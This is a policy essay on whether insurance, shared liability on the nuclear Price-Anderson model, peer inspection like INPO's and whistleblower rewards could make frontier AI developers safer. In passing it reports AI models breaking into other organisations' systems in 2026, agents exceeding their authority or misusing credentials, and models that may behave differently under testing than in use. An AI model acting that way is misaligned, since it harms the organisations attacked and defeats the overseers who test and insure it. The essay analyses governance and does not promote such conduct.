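Some insurers also pay for safety research. US car insurers funded crash ratings, which no single driver would have paid for. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) also credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after US states made employers liable for injuries. Factories changed in many other ways over those 19 years, so the insurers' share of the credit is hard to know.

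### Trout's two-step test

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably gain from the policies he recommends, though he says it did not fund his research. His test for whether insurance will reduce harm has two steps.

1. **Does something already make the client take too little care, and could an insurer correct it?** If a company already bore the full cost of its accidents and judged the risks well, insurance could only make it more careless.
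2. **Will this insurer, in this market, actually correct it?** The answer depends on the client, the risk, the type of insurer and how insurers compete.

The small driller passes the first step because it can't pay for a spill. Trout lists other reasons a company might take too little care. Its founders may be overconfident, its managers may expect to have moved on before a rare accident happens, and it may expect a government bailout. An insurer can counter some of these by charging now for a loss that might come in 20 years, provided it is better than the client at thinking about rare events. Trout argues that it usually is, partly because regulators make insurers hold capital against such events. European insurers, for example, must hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200.

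Trout finds little evidence that the largest AI developers are judgment-proof in the usual sense, so his case for insuring them depends more on overconfidence, competition and the way rivals share the benefits of safety research. But he accepts that a large enough catastrophe, or a collapse in investors' confidence, would leave them unable to pay.

### What happened when Texas made drillers buy bonds

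*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) provides the best evidence on judgment-proof companies. Texas had thousands of tiny oil and gas companies, and four in five earned less than about $1 million a year. When a well stops producing, its owner has to plug it to prevent leaks. A small company could instead go bankrupt and leave an "orphan" well for the state to deal with.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to have a bond. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months and companies couldn't change them, so Boomhower could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet. He also used neighbouring Louisiana to check that industry-wide changes didn't explain the results.

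Many of the smallest companies left the industry, while the largest barely reacted, as the figures in Boomhower's online appendix show.

| Companies by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 percent | 28.3 percent | 8.4 percent |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 percent | 13.5 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 percent | 7.1 percent | 4.3 percent |

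(Each year runs from March to the following February.)

Oil and gas output fell by about 5 percent among the smallest four-fifths of companies. Most of that production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, and some of the most expensive production stopped.

Environmental harm also fell. Companies leaving the industry had been orphaning about 16 wells a month, and this fell to about 3. Adjusted for company size, orphan wells per lease (the right to drill on a piece of land) fell by 65 percent. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter overall. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, reports a clear drop among small drillers and no meaningful change among large ones.

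After the law, blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69 percent, or 51 percent when Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana. This evidence is weaker because he couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies and had to compare the whole state before and after the law, when other things may also have changed.

Part of the improvement came from better practices and part from the worst companies leaving. Premiums depended on a driller's finances and safety record, so a bond would have been expensive for a company with little money and many past violations.

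A bond also leaves less room for moral hazard than ordinary insurance. If the driller fails to clean up, the company that issued the bond pays the state and then seeks repayment from the driller. According to AssuredPartners' *What New Mexico’s Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, issuers usually require collateral worth 50 to 100 percent of the bond, plus an annual premium of 2.5 to 3.5 percent. At those rates, a driller with a $50,000 bond would pay up to $1,750 a year and have at least $25,000 of its own money at stake.

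### How the Texas rule wore out

The improvement didn't solve the problem. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37 percent more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. The state had not raised the bond amounts since 1991. A company with 99 wells can still cover them all with a $50,000 bond, although plugging them at $20,000 each would cost almost $2 million.

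Companies can also sell a well before they have to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states. Among the wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that passed from large companies to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large companies kept. Some sellers may have found buyers who could run old wells more cheaply, but we would also expect this pattern if sellers were getting rid of the cleanup bill.

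An AI developer could do something similar by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. An insurance requirement should therefore apply to whoever trains or runs the model, and the required amount should rise with the possible damage.

### Do AI developers resemble small drillers?

For most accidents, the largest AI developers resemble the largest drillers, whose behavior hardly changed when Texas required bonds. A company with $50 billion in assets can pay for a $10 million mistake, so requiring it to insure against one gives it little new reason to be careful. The same company could not pay for a disaster costing $1 trillion, which puts it in the position of a small driller. The Texas evidence is therefore most relevant to catastrophic risk, where insurance is also hardest to buy.

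The bond issuers in Texas also had an easier job than an AI insurer would. They could look at a driller's past violations, and a spill at one company's well didn't cause spills at the others. An AI developer has no record of catastrophes to examine. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one flaw could harm all of them at once.

The departure of small companies might not reduce harm in AI either. In Texas, their departure moved production to companies with better records. An expensive insurance requirement would probably also favour the largest AI developers, but there is no comparable evidence that they are the safest. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest, and models from both broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

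### Why cyber insurers learned so little

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that took them. Insurers could revise their terms every year, much faster than a government could revise its rules. Advocates of AI insurance now make nearly the same argument.

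*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers lacked data because companies could usually keep attacks secret, except for breaches of personal information, which they had to report. Hackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, caught insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

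Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company could truthfully answer yes even if some old accounts lacked it. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a client that improved its security often paid the same as before.

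Competition made it hard for insurers to assess clients more thoroughly. Suppose one insurer sends engineers to test a client's network for two weeks, while another asks for a ten-page form. Both charge a premium of $100,000. Most clients would choose the form, and the insurer that sends engineers also has to pay them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light. This resembles the price competition among auditors in Gujarat, except that the insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a client. That loss was apparently not enough to make thorough checks profitable, because an insurer can stay solvent if its premiums are right on average.

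### When a lawyer is cheaper than a fix

Insurers also had a financial reason to reduce lawsuits instead of breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study, which found that a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. An insurer could save a lot of money by making its client harder to sue.

Insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation of a breach. They sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because the victims could use the record in court. Trout says the lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was hacked. The company is then less likely to fix the cause, and the insurer learns less about which precautions work.

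An insurer's payoff depends on what its client owes, which is only a proxy for harm. If a $200,000 security upgrade would prevent a breach, but $50,000 of legal work would prevent the $500,000 settlement that follows it, the insurer will prefer the legal work.

AI insurers could face the same choice after an incident like the Hugging Face attack. The report by METR and Redwood Research was useful because it described OpenAI's failures in detail, but an insurer facing a large claim might have advised OpenAI not to allow its publication. Trout and his critics agree that requiring companies to report incidents would be a partial remedy. The US passed such a law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, twenty years after California's first law on data breaches.

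### What insurers changed after the ransomware losses

Trout replies that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. Insurers have also largely agreed on a few precautions clients must take, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for attacks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

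This is good evidence that insurers can tighten their conditions after losing money. It is weaker evidence that they reduced harm, since neither source shows how many breaches the new conditions prevented. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but that mainly shows insurers are charging enough to cover their claims. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, is more critical, saying in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify clients' safeguards.

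Trout's other defence of insurers is that even crude premiums can help. If an insurer charges an AI developer $100 for every thousand hours its agents run, the developer has a reason to run fewer agents, or at least to think harder about whether it needs them. But the premium gives it no reason to run safer agents, because they would be charged at the same rate.

AI insurers have one advantage in that they can test a model cheaply by attacking it themselves, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. The result is useful only if the model behaves the same way when customers use it.

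### What AI insurance covers in late 2026

Most companies that use AI have no insurance policy written for it. They rely on ordinary liability or cyber policies, which often don't mention AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls under such "silent" cover, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims, while others are narrower, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO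 Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to apply the AI exclusions it had requested. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were still spreading in November and that many clients hadn't checked their policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that it would advise clients who lost their AI cover to go elsewhere.

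Other insurers now sell policies specifically for AI.

| Insurer | What the policy covers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models, up to $50 million |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by AI at small and medium businesses |
| QBE | Fines under the EU's AI Act, if the company can show that it complied with the Act's governance rules |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | Losses when a smaller business's AI agents exceed their authority, expose data or give unsafe answers |

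A start-up called Harbor wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If this works, Harbor will have much better information than a cyber insurer gets from a questionnaire, and a financial reason to use it well. But it had raised only $10 million by October, so it could not pay for a large disaster on its own.

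None of these policies comes close to covering what a frontier developer might owe. Insurers who specialise in AI estimate that the largest developers could be liable for tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of Testudo, one of these insurers, said developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover does not exist.

### What an AI insurer tests

Insurers often decide whether to cover a model by running simulations to see how frequently it makes mistakes. Hindustan Times describes this as a de facto audit. Unlike an ordinary auditor, the insurer has to pay if its assessment is too lenient.

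The size of the policy limits how much a catastrophe can cost the insurer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and the insurer would pay at most $50 million. Its expected loss is at most $50,000 a year, so it has little reason to spend $1 million looking for what might cause one. If the same model also has a 20 percent chance each year of making a $5 million error in a customer's accounts, the expected loss from that error is $1 million a year, and the insurer will investigate that risk first.

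A policy can also exclude the risks that matter most, which leaves the insurer with no reason to test for them. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems, meaning those that the client can't explain. That could rule out nearly any frontier model, since Anthropic told investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

QBE's policy pays a fine only if the company can show that it followed the EU's governance rules. This gives the company a strong reason to document its compliance, but the model becomes safer only to the extent that the rules improve it.

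Experience with ordinary cyberattacks may not help AI insurers much either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in that figure, but multi-factor authentication was not designed to stop an agent from misusing a password its owner gave it.

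Insurance can also discourage honest reporting. The investor David Sacks, who is on a White House task force on AI, suggested using insurance to enforce the voluntary White House Accord. If employees reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny executives coverage for lawsuits against them personally. This would give executives more reason to fix reported problems, but also to prevent written reports.

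### What compulsory AI insurance would have to cover

Like AI Frontiers, Trout supports compulsory insurance, but only for catastrophic risks. He thinks a broad requirement that covered everyday accidents would do less good. That is consistent with what happened in Texas, where the rule changed little at companies that could already pay.

The required cover would have to be very large to make much difference. The developer in the first section has $50 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Without insurance, its expected loss is $50 million, while the expected harm is $1 billion. A law requiring it to buy $50 million of cover would change almost nothing, because the developer could have paid that amount itself.

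If the law requires $100 billion of cover, a fair premium is $100 million a year, on top of the $50 million the developer still expects to lose from its own assets. The developer then bears $150 million of the $1 billion in expected annual harm, three times as much as before but still only 15 percent. The insurer also has a reason to spend millions on inspection. But some disasters would exhaust any plausible policy. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

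### Who could sell it?

No private insurer offers close to $100 billion of cover to one developer. Insurers reduced or stopped terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and some large construction projects halted because lenders wouldn't proceed without that cover.

A developer might try to meet the requirement by using a "captive", a subsidiary that exists to insure its parent. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks. But a captive isn't independent, and if its money comes from the parent, it adds nothing to what the parent could already pay, so Trout would bar developers from using one. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer that AI developers own together. If they refused to form one, he would have the government make insurers share the risk in a joint pool.

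A government could also promise to pay losses above a certain level, as some people in the industry want. That would make the insurance easier to sell, but it would weaken the developer's incentive to be safe unless the government charged for it. After 2001, the US government provided terrorism cover at subsidised rates to get business moving again. If insurers refused to cover a popular AI model, the government could face the same pressure, and giving in would subsidise a dangerous project that the refusal should have stopped.

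### Insurance without liability

Even a well-funded insurer pays only what its client legally owes. After a near miss, a developer owes nothing for the larger harm it risked, so its insurer has no reason to charge for that risk. The insurer also pays nothing if a court decides that the developer took reasonable care, or if nobody can trace the harm to the model.

This is why *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) combines its insurance proposals with strict liability for some AI harms. Trout also thinks insurance works best when victims don't have to prove negligence. The insurer can then save less by disputing fault, so it has more reason to prevent the accident.

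Schwarcz and Wolff have the opposite worry, that more liability will lead developers to buy more insurance, and that carelessly priced insurance will weaken the incentive liability was meant to create. Both concerns can be right. In the driller's case, full liability with a fixed premium gave the company less reason to buy the valve than it had without insurance. But no insurer would offer a discount for the valve if the law didn't make the driller pay for spills.

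A legislature that wanted insurers to price near misses would also have to let them cover punitive damages. California and several other states forbid this because the punishment is supposed to fall on the wrongdoer. Under Weil's proposal, a developer would pay punitive damages for the disaster it risked. If insurers can't cover those damages, they have no reason to charge for that part of the risk or to help prevent it.

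## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: shared liability and inspection by peers

Federal law makes the owners of every large US nuclear reactor help pay for a serious accident at any one of them, so a careless operator can cost the other owners money as well as its insurers. The owners also inspect each other's plants through an institute they founded after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Trout wants the largest AI developers to adopt a similar arrangement.

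### Who pays after a reactor accident

In the 1950s, power companies would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started. The system now works in four steps:

1. Victims can sue the operator or anyone else involved, such as the reactor's manufacturer, but the operator's coverage pays in either case. This is called channelling liability. After the worst accidents, operators can't escape payment by showing that they took reasonable care.
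2. The operator's private insurance pays the first $500 million. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, operators buy this cover for each site, not each reactor. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator.)
3. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum charge at about $158 million per reactor, for 95 reactors. Owners pay it in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million.
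4. Liability stops when that money runs out, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

| Damage to the public | Paid by the operator's insurer | Charge on each of the 95 reactors | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $4.3 billion | $500 million | $40 million | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $158 million | About $14.5 billion |

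(A surcharge of up to 5 percent for claims and legal costs raises the total available from $15.5 billion to a little over $16 billion.)

In the $4.3 billion accident, a company with 20 reactors would owe $800 million even if it played no part. The company that caused the accident would owe $40 million if it owned only one reactor.

This gives each owner far more reason to worry about other owners' reactors than its own. If every reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that triggers the full charge, an owner with one reactor expects to pay about $16,000 a year for accidents at its own reactor and $1.5 million for accidents at all the others.

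### Does the cap make operators careless?

Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy because operators don't pay to insure damage above it. The subsidy's value depends heavily on the odds of a very large accident. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, $84 billion of it above the cap, the subsidy is worth $840,000 a year to the reactor's owner. At 1 in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million a year.

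Published estimates of the subsidy vary even more. Dubin and Rothwell valued it in 1990 at about $22 million per reactor per year, under a higher cap that Congress had just adopted. The system provided only about $660 million in coverage when they studied the Act's effect on safety incentives in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987). The economists Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the 1990 calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

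A large subsidy may make operators only slightly less careful. A company with $5 billion in assets can't pay for a $100 billion accident with or without a cap, so the cap removes little of its incentive to prevent one. The company would also lose its reactor in an accident. Sharing costs may reduce care more than the cap does, since an operator pays only a small part of the damage between $500 million and the cap.

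The private insurers who sell the first layer try to counter this by inspecting plants and adding surcharges for poor engineering. They have also judged the odds of an accident fairly well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. The leading government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate. But their losses stop at the policy limit, so this doesn't show that they could price a $100 billion disaster.

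### Why operators agreed to inspect each other

Congress added the charge on all reactors in 1975, but owners did not start inspecting each other's plants then. Trout thinks this is because they would pay the charge only after an accident, and that they started later because they were paying premiums in advance. The charge may also have been too small to prompt inspections, since it was then only $5 million per reactor.

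The accident at Three Mile Island gave owners a stronger reason to care about safety. It released little radiation, but the public and regulators turned against the whole industry, not just the plant's owner. The accident was also avoidable. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. Operators there recovered, but nobody made sure the crew at Three Mile Island learned from it.

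The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year, partly in response to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Every US nuclear operator has belonged to it ever since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that owners had realised one company's actions affected all of them.

But that interest can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge in court. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle before more came out.

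### How a rating reaches the chief executive and the insurer

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of 15 to 20 people, including engineers and reactor operators from other companies, watches staff at work and tests them in a control room simulator. The team compares what it sees with standards that INPO and the industry write together, which often exceed legal requirements. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. People on loan take home ideas from the plants they visit, so their employers benefit too.

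At the end of a visit, the team rates the plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a substantially reduced margin of safety, and gives the rating to the company's chief executive. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), describes annual meetings at which INPO's head showed them to the assembled chief executives. An executive who might ignore a regulator's report may find it harder to ignore being at the bottom of a list that other chief executives have seen.

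Ratings can also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Most operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that they own. NEIL requires INPO membership, reads INPO's reports and uses its inspections when setting premiums. INPO can suspend a member, which would make insurance hard to get, but by 2007 it had never needed to.

If peer pressure fails, INPO can turn to the regulator. Trout, citing Rees, says INPO once forced out a plant owner's two top executives by giving the NRC damaging information. INPO also has to make sure the NRC hears about any defect that federal rules require someone to report. So INPO can't keep everything confidential, and the prospect of NRC action gives plant owners more reason to heed its private warnings.

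### Did peer inspection make plants safer?

The industry's record improved greatly. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation exposure and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

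These figures can't show how much INPO contributed. Every operator joined, so there are no uninspected plants to compare against, and the NRC tightened its rules over the same period. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives most of the credit to the companies that run the plants.

From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices, which made a better comparison possible. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the sold reactors with the others before and after the sales and found that safety had, if anything, improved, although some people had feared that the new owners would cut corners. The sold plants had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, exposed their workers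 to less radiation, and produced more electricity.

Hausman suggests that the new owners were more careful because shutdowns cost them more. Under the old system, utilities could often recover their costs from customers. A 1,000-megawatt plant that earns $30 per megawatt-hour loses $720,000 each day it is shut. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, safety and output had become complementary tasks, so a stronger reward for output also encouraged maintenance.

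The improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The safest reading is that the sales did not make routine safety measurably worse. Neither study could measure the risk of a meltdown.

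These studies show that operators can face market prices without safety collapsing, at least when they already have inspections and a strong regulator. Hausman gives much of the credit to a regulator that could close an unsafe plant. The studies do not show that peer inspection works, because INPO inspected both groups of plants.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's inspectors had found it when they visited the plant during that time.

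The cost of a shutdown worked against safety at Davis-Besse. The NRC wanted plants of this type to check for cracks by the end of 2001. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the next refueling shutdown, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed largely to save the company money. An operator that loses money each day its plant is closed has good reason to prevent breakdowns, but also to put off looking for problems that might keep the plant closed.

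FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million fine and another $28 million to resolve a criminal case over false statements to the NRC. The two-year shutdown cost it around $600 million, about 18 times the two payments combined.

INPO calls the discovery a defining moment for the industry. It had every plant discuss the case with its managers, made safety culture part of its evaluations and began sending specialists to look for this kind of corrosion. These were sensible steps, and sharing lessons was INPO's purpose, but they came after the warning signs at Davis-Besse had gone unheeded. INPO's ratings are confidential, so the public can't check whether plants with good ratings have fewer serious problems.

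### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout favours compulsory catastrophe insurance for only the few developers at the frontier. The insurer could not exclude risks such as weapons of mass destruction and failures of critical infrastructure, and the policy would have to cover at least about $2 billion. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. He expects few or no offers above about $500 million.

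The shortage is partly intentional, because it would push developers towards the mutual he prefers. His fallback, a joint pool of insurers, would charge more, whereas a mutual would return its surplus to its members. He also expects a mutual to invest more in safety research, since all its members would share the benefits.

With five equal members, a $2 billion loss would cost each of them $400 million. Each member would therefore pay a fifth of a loss caused by a rival, compared with about 1 percent per reactor in the nuclear system. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as INPO does, and learn far more about a model than an outside insurer could.

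It would also let developers check each other's judgment. Trout worries about a founder who wrongly believes a system is safe and releases it alone. If five developers judge independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them releases it, acting alone, is 41 percent. If release required three of the five to agree, the chance would fall below 1 percent, provided they voted honestly. However, rivals would have a commercial reason to vote against a safe model.

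The mutual would be financially fragile at first. At a premium of 8 percent, five members would pay in $800 million a year, so a single full claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. A flaw common to all their models could produce several claims at once. The members would probably have to promise extra money after a disaster, as reactor owners do.

The nuclear mutual, NEIL, is also an imperfect precedent because it mainly covers damage to members' own plants and the income they lose while a plant is closed. Separate insurers cover harm to the public. Small breakdowns give NEIL regular claims to learn from, and operators already have good reason to protect their own reactors. An AI developer's worst accident might leave its data centres undamaged, and a mutual for AI developers might have no claims to learn from until the first catastrophe.

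Premiums would also be a weak incentive. If releasing a model a month early adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 billion claim, the fair extra premium is $2 million. A developer that expects to earn $100 million from that month will pay it. To stop the release, the mutual would have to refuse cover, which under a compulsory scheme would amount to taking away the developer's licence.

### Why nuclear operators had an easier job

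A nuclear operator rarely lost customers by helping another fix its pumps. Most operators were regional monopolies for INPO's first two decades, and even after the sales they did not compete to release a new reactor every few months. An AI developer, by contrast, can lose customers within weeks to a rival with a better model.

Reactor designs also change slowly. US plants use two basic types of reactor, and a lesson about a valve can stay useful for decades. Frontier models have much in common, but a safeguard that works on one may fail on its successor. INPO's inspectors can compare a plant with established good practice, while AI researchers still disagree about which tests are informative.

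The largest difference may be the regulator. When INPO tells a chief executive that a plant is in trouble, the executive knows that the NRC could close it. California has so far only proposed emergency shutdown powers for AI. The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the EU market, but that would not stop a company from training or using it in the US.

Offshore oil is in some ways a closer match to AI than nuclear power is, because oil companies compete and guard their technology. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the co-chairman of a White House commission said it might recommend a body like INPO in addition to strong federal regulation, according to *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010). The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it inside its main lobbying group, the American Petroleum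 Institute. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because it thinks that would damage its objectivity. AI's nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, though Trout says it is still very far from resembling INPO.

### What antitrust law and trade secrets would allow

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers can generally share information about attacks on their models or write common safety standards. An agreement to delay their next models by six months would be much riskier, because it would limit what customers can buy. Developers could not defend it simply by arguing that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

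A mutual's power to refuse cover raises a similar problem. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. If established AI developers denied cover to a cheaper newcomer, the newcomer could accuse them of similarly shutting out a competitor. Federal law exempts some insurance business from antitrust rules where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts.

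Trout thinks a well-designed mandate could protect cooperation on safety from antitrust claims, but the legislature would have to write that protection carefully. Congress could grant an exemption directly. If a state created the mutual and developers controlled it, courts would expect state officials to supervise its decisions. It would be safer still to let independent staff decide which developers to insure and to give rejected developers a right of appeal. That would give members less control over who joins, but it would also reduce the peer pressure that made INPO effective.

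In July 2026 TerraPower became the first developer of advanced reactors to join INPO, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). An AI mutual would need to admit new companies on similar terms, because one careless outsider could damage the reputation of all its members.

Trade secrets are harder to handle in AI than in nuclear power. INPO's members are not allowed to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and they keep some information about costs and power sales to themselves. That works because inspecting a cooling system reveals little about the owner's prices. But an engineer who inspects a rival's training run may learn the methods that make its model better.

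The mutual could limit sharing to incident reports, ways around safeguards, and monitoring failures. For deeper inspections, it could use permanent staff and bar them from working for another developer for a year afterwards. Some secrets would still get out, because inspectors would remember what they had learned. Developers might respond by keeping inspectors away from their newest models, which are the ones the mutual would most need to understand.

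### Did the 2026 incidents create a shared stake?

The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by other companies' models gave AI developers some of the problems that reactor owners had after Three Mile Island. Nonprofit groups sued five companies together, and California's proposed rules would cover careful and careless developers alike. OpenAI defended itself by saying that its rivals face the same challenge, which also encourages the public to judge the industry as a whole.

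But no developer had to pay for another's incident, and a developer can gain customers when a rival is disgraced. The companies also responded more individually than the nuclear industry, where reactor owners founded a common inspectorate within months. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, but each would choose its own, and neither agreed to inspection by competitors.

A legislature could give frontier developers a financial stake in each other's safety by copying the third step of Price-Anderson and charging all of them after a catastrophe at any one. Reactor owners' inaction after 1975 suggests that a small charge would do little. If the charge were $1 billion, a developer that knew of a rival's reckless training run would have good reason to confront the rival or tell a regulator. After an accident, however, all the developers would have an interest in keeping damaging evidence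 out of court, as the reactor owners did. The law would need to require public incident reports and allow employees to disclose anything their company left out.

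## US rewards for reporting fraud: incentives for people inside the company

Employees who could expose what a company left out of its incident reports, including the manager who wrote them, usually have little to gain by doing so. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine for skipping a safety test, while the manager who skipped it may have already collected a bonus for launching on time. An engineer may lose their job for telling a regulator that a safety filter only blocks the prompts on a public list. US law has paid people to report fraud since the Civil War, and economists have measured some of the effects.

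### How the SEC's program works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has rewarded whistleblowers since 2011. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower must provide original information, drawn from their own knowledge or analysis, before the SEC asks for it. The information must lead to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. The SEC then pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, so if it collects $20 million, the whistleblower receives $2 million to $6 million.

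The SEC generally may not reveal anything that could identify a whistleblower, and people who report through a lawyer can stay anonymous until they claim a reward. Employees whose company retaliates after they report to the SEC can sue for their jobs back and double the pay they lost. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to keep people from going to the SEC. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements under that rule.

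The program mostly excludes people whose job is to find wrongdoing, such as compliance staff and auditors. They can usually collect a reward only if they first report the problem internally and wait 120 days, or if investors would otherwise suffer serious harm. This stops auditors from collecting rewards for finding problems their client already pays them to find. But a similar exclusion in AI would cover the safety team, whose members know most about which safety work is superficial. A frontier developer can also release a new model before a 120-day wait ends.

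### Did rewards reduce fraud?

The SEC's program applied to nearly every public company at once, so researchers had no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used differences in state law to create one. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia already rewarded people who reported financial fraud against the state, which could include fraud at companies in which its pension fund had invested. The SEC's program therefore changed less for those companies than for others.

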